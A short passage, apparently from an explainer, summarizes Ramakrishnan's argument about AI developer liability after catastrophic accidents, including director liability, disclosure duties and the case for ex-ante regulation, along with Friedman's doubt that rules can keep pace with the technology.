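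After a serious accident, a developer may have a reason to take more risk. If it expects to lose everything when the victims' case reaches court, a second accident costs it little, while a very profitable new product might save the company. Ramakrishnan suggests several laws to counter these incentives. Developers could owe extra damages if they failed to investigate and disclose an accident or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, directors could become personally liable if they hadn't hired such evaluators. But directors' wealth would cover only a tiny part of a $200 billion loss.

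He concludes that governments also need to regulate AI before accidents happen and give independent experts the power to check developers' work. In 2024 he had argued for relying on liability law instead, but he changed his mind as AI systems began to show highly dangerous capabilities. In the main example, a regulator could require the $120 million programme. That would be the right requirement for any total loss above $33.3 billion, regardless of how much the developer owned.

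The regulator would still have to know which programme works and check that the developer follows it. Friedman doubts that rules can keep pace with the technology. For example, a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size could miss smaller models that later become just as dangerous.
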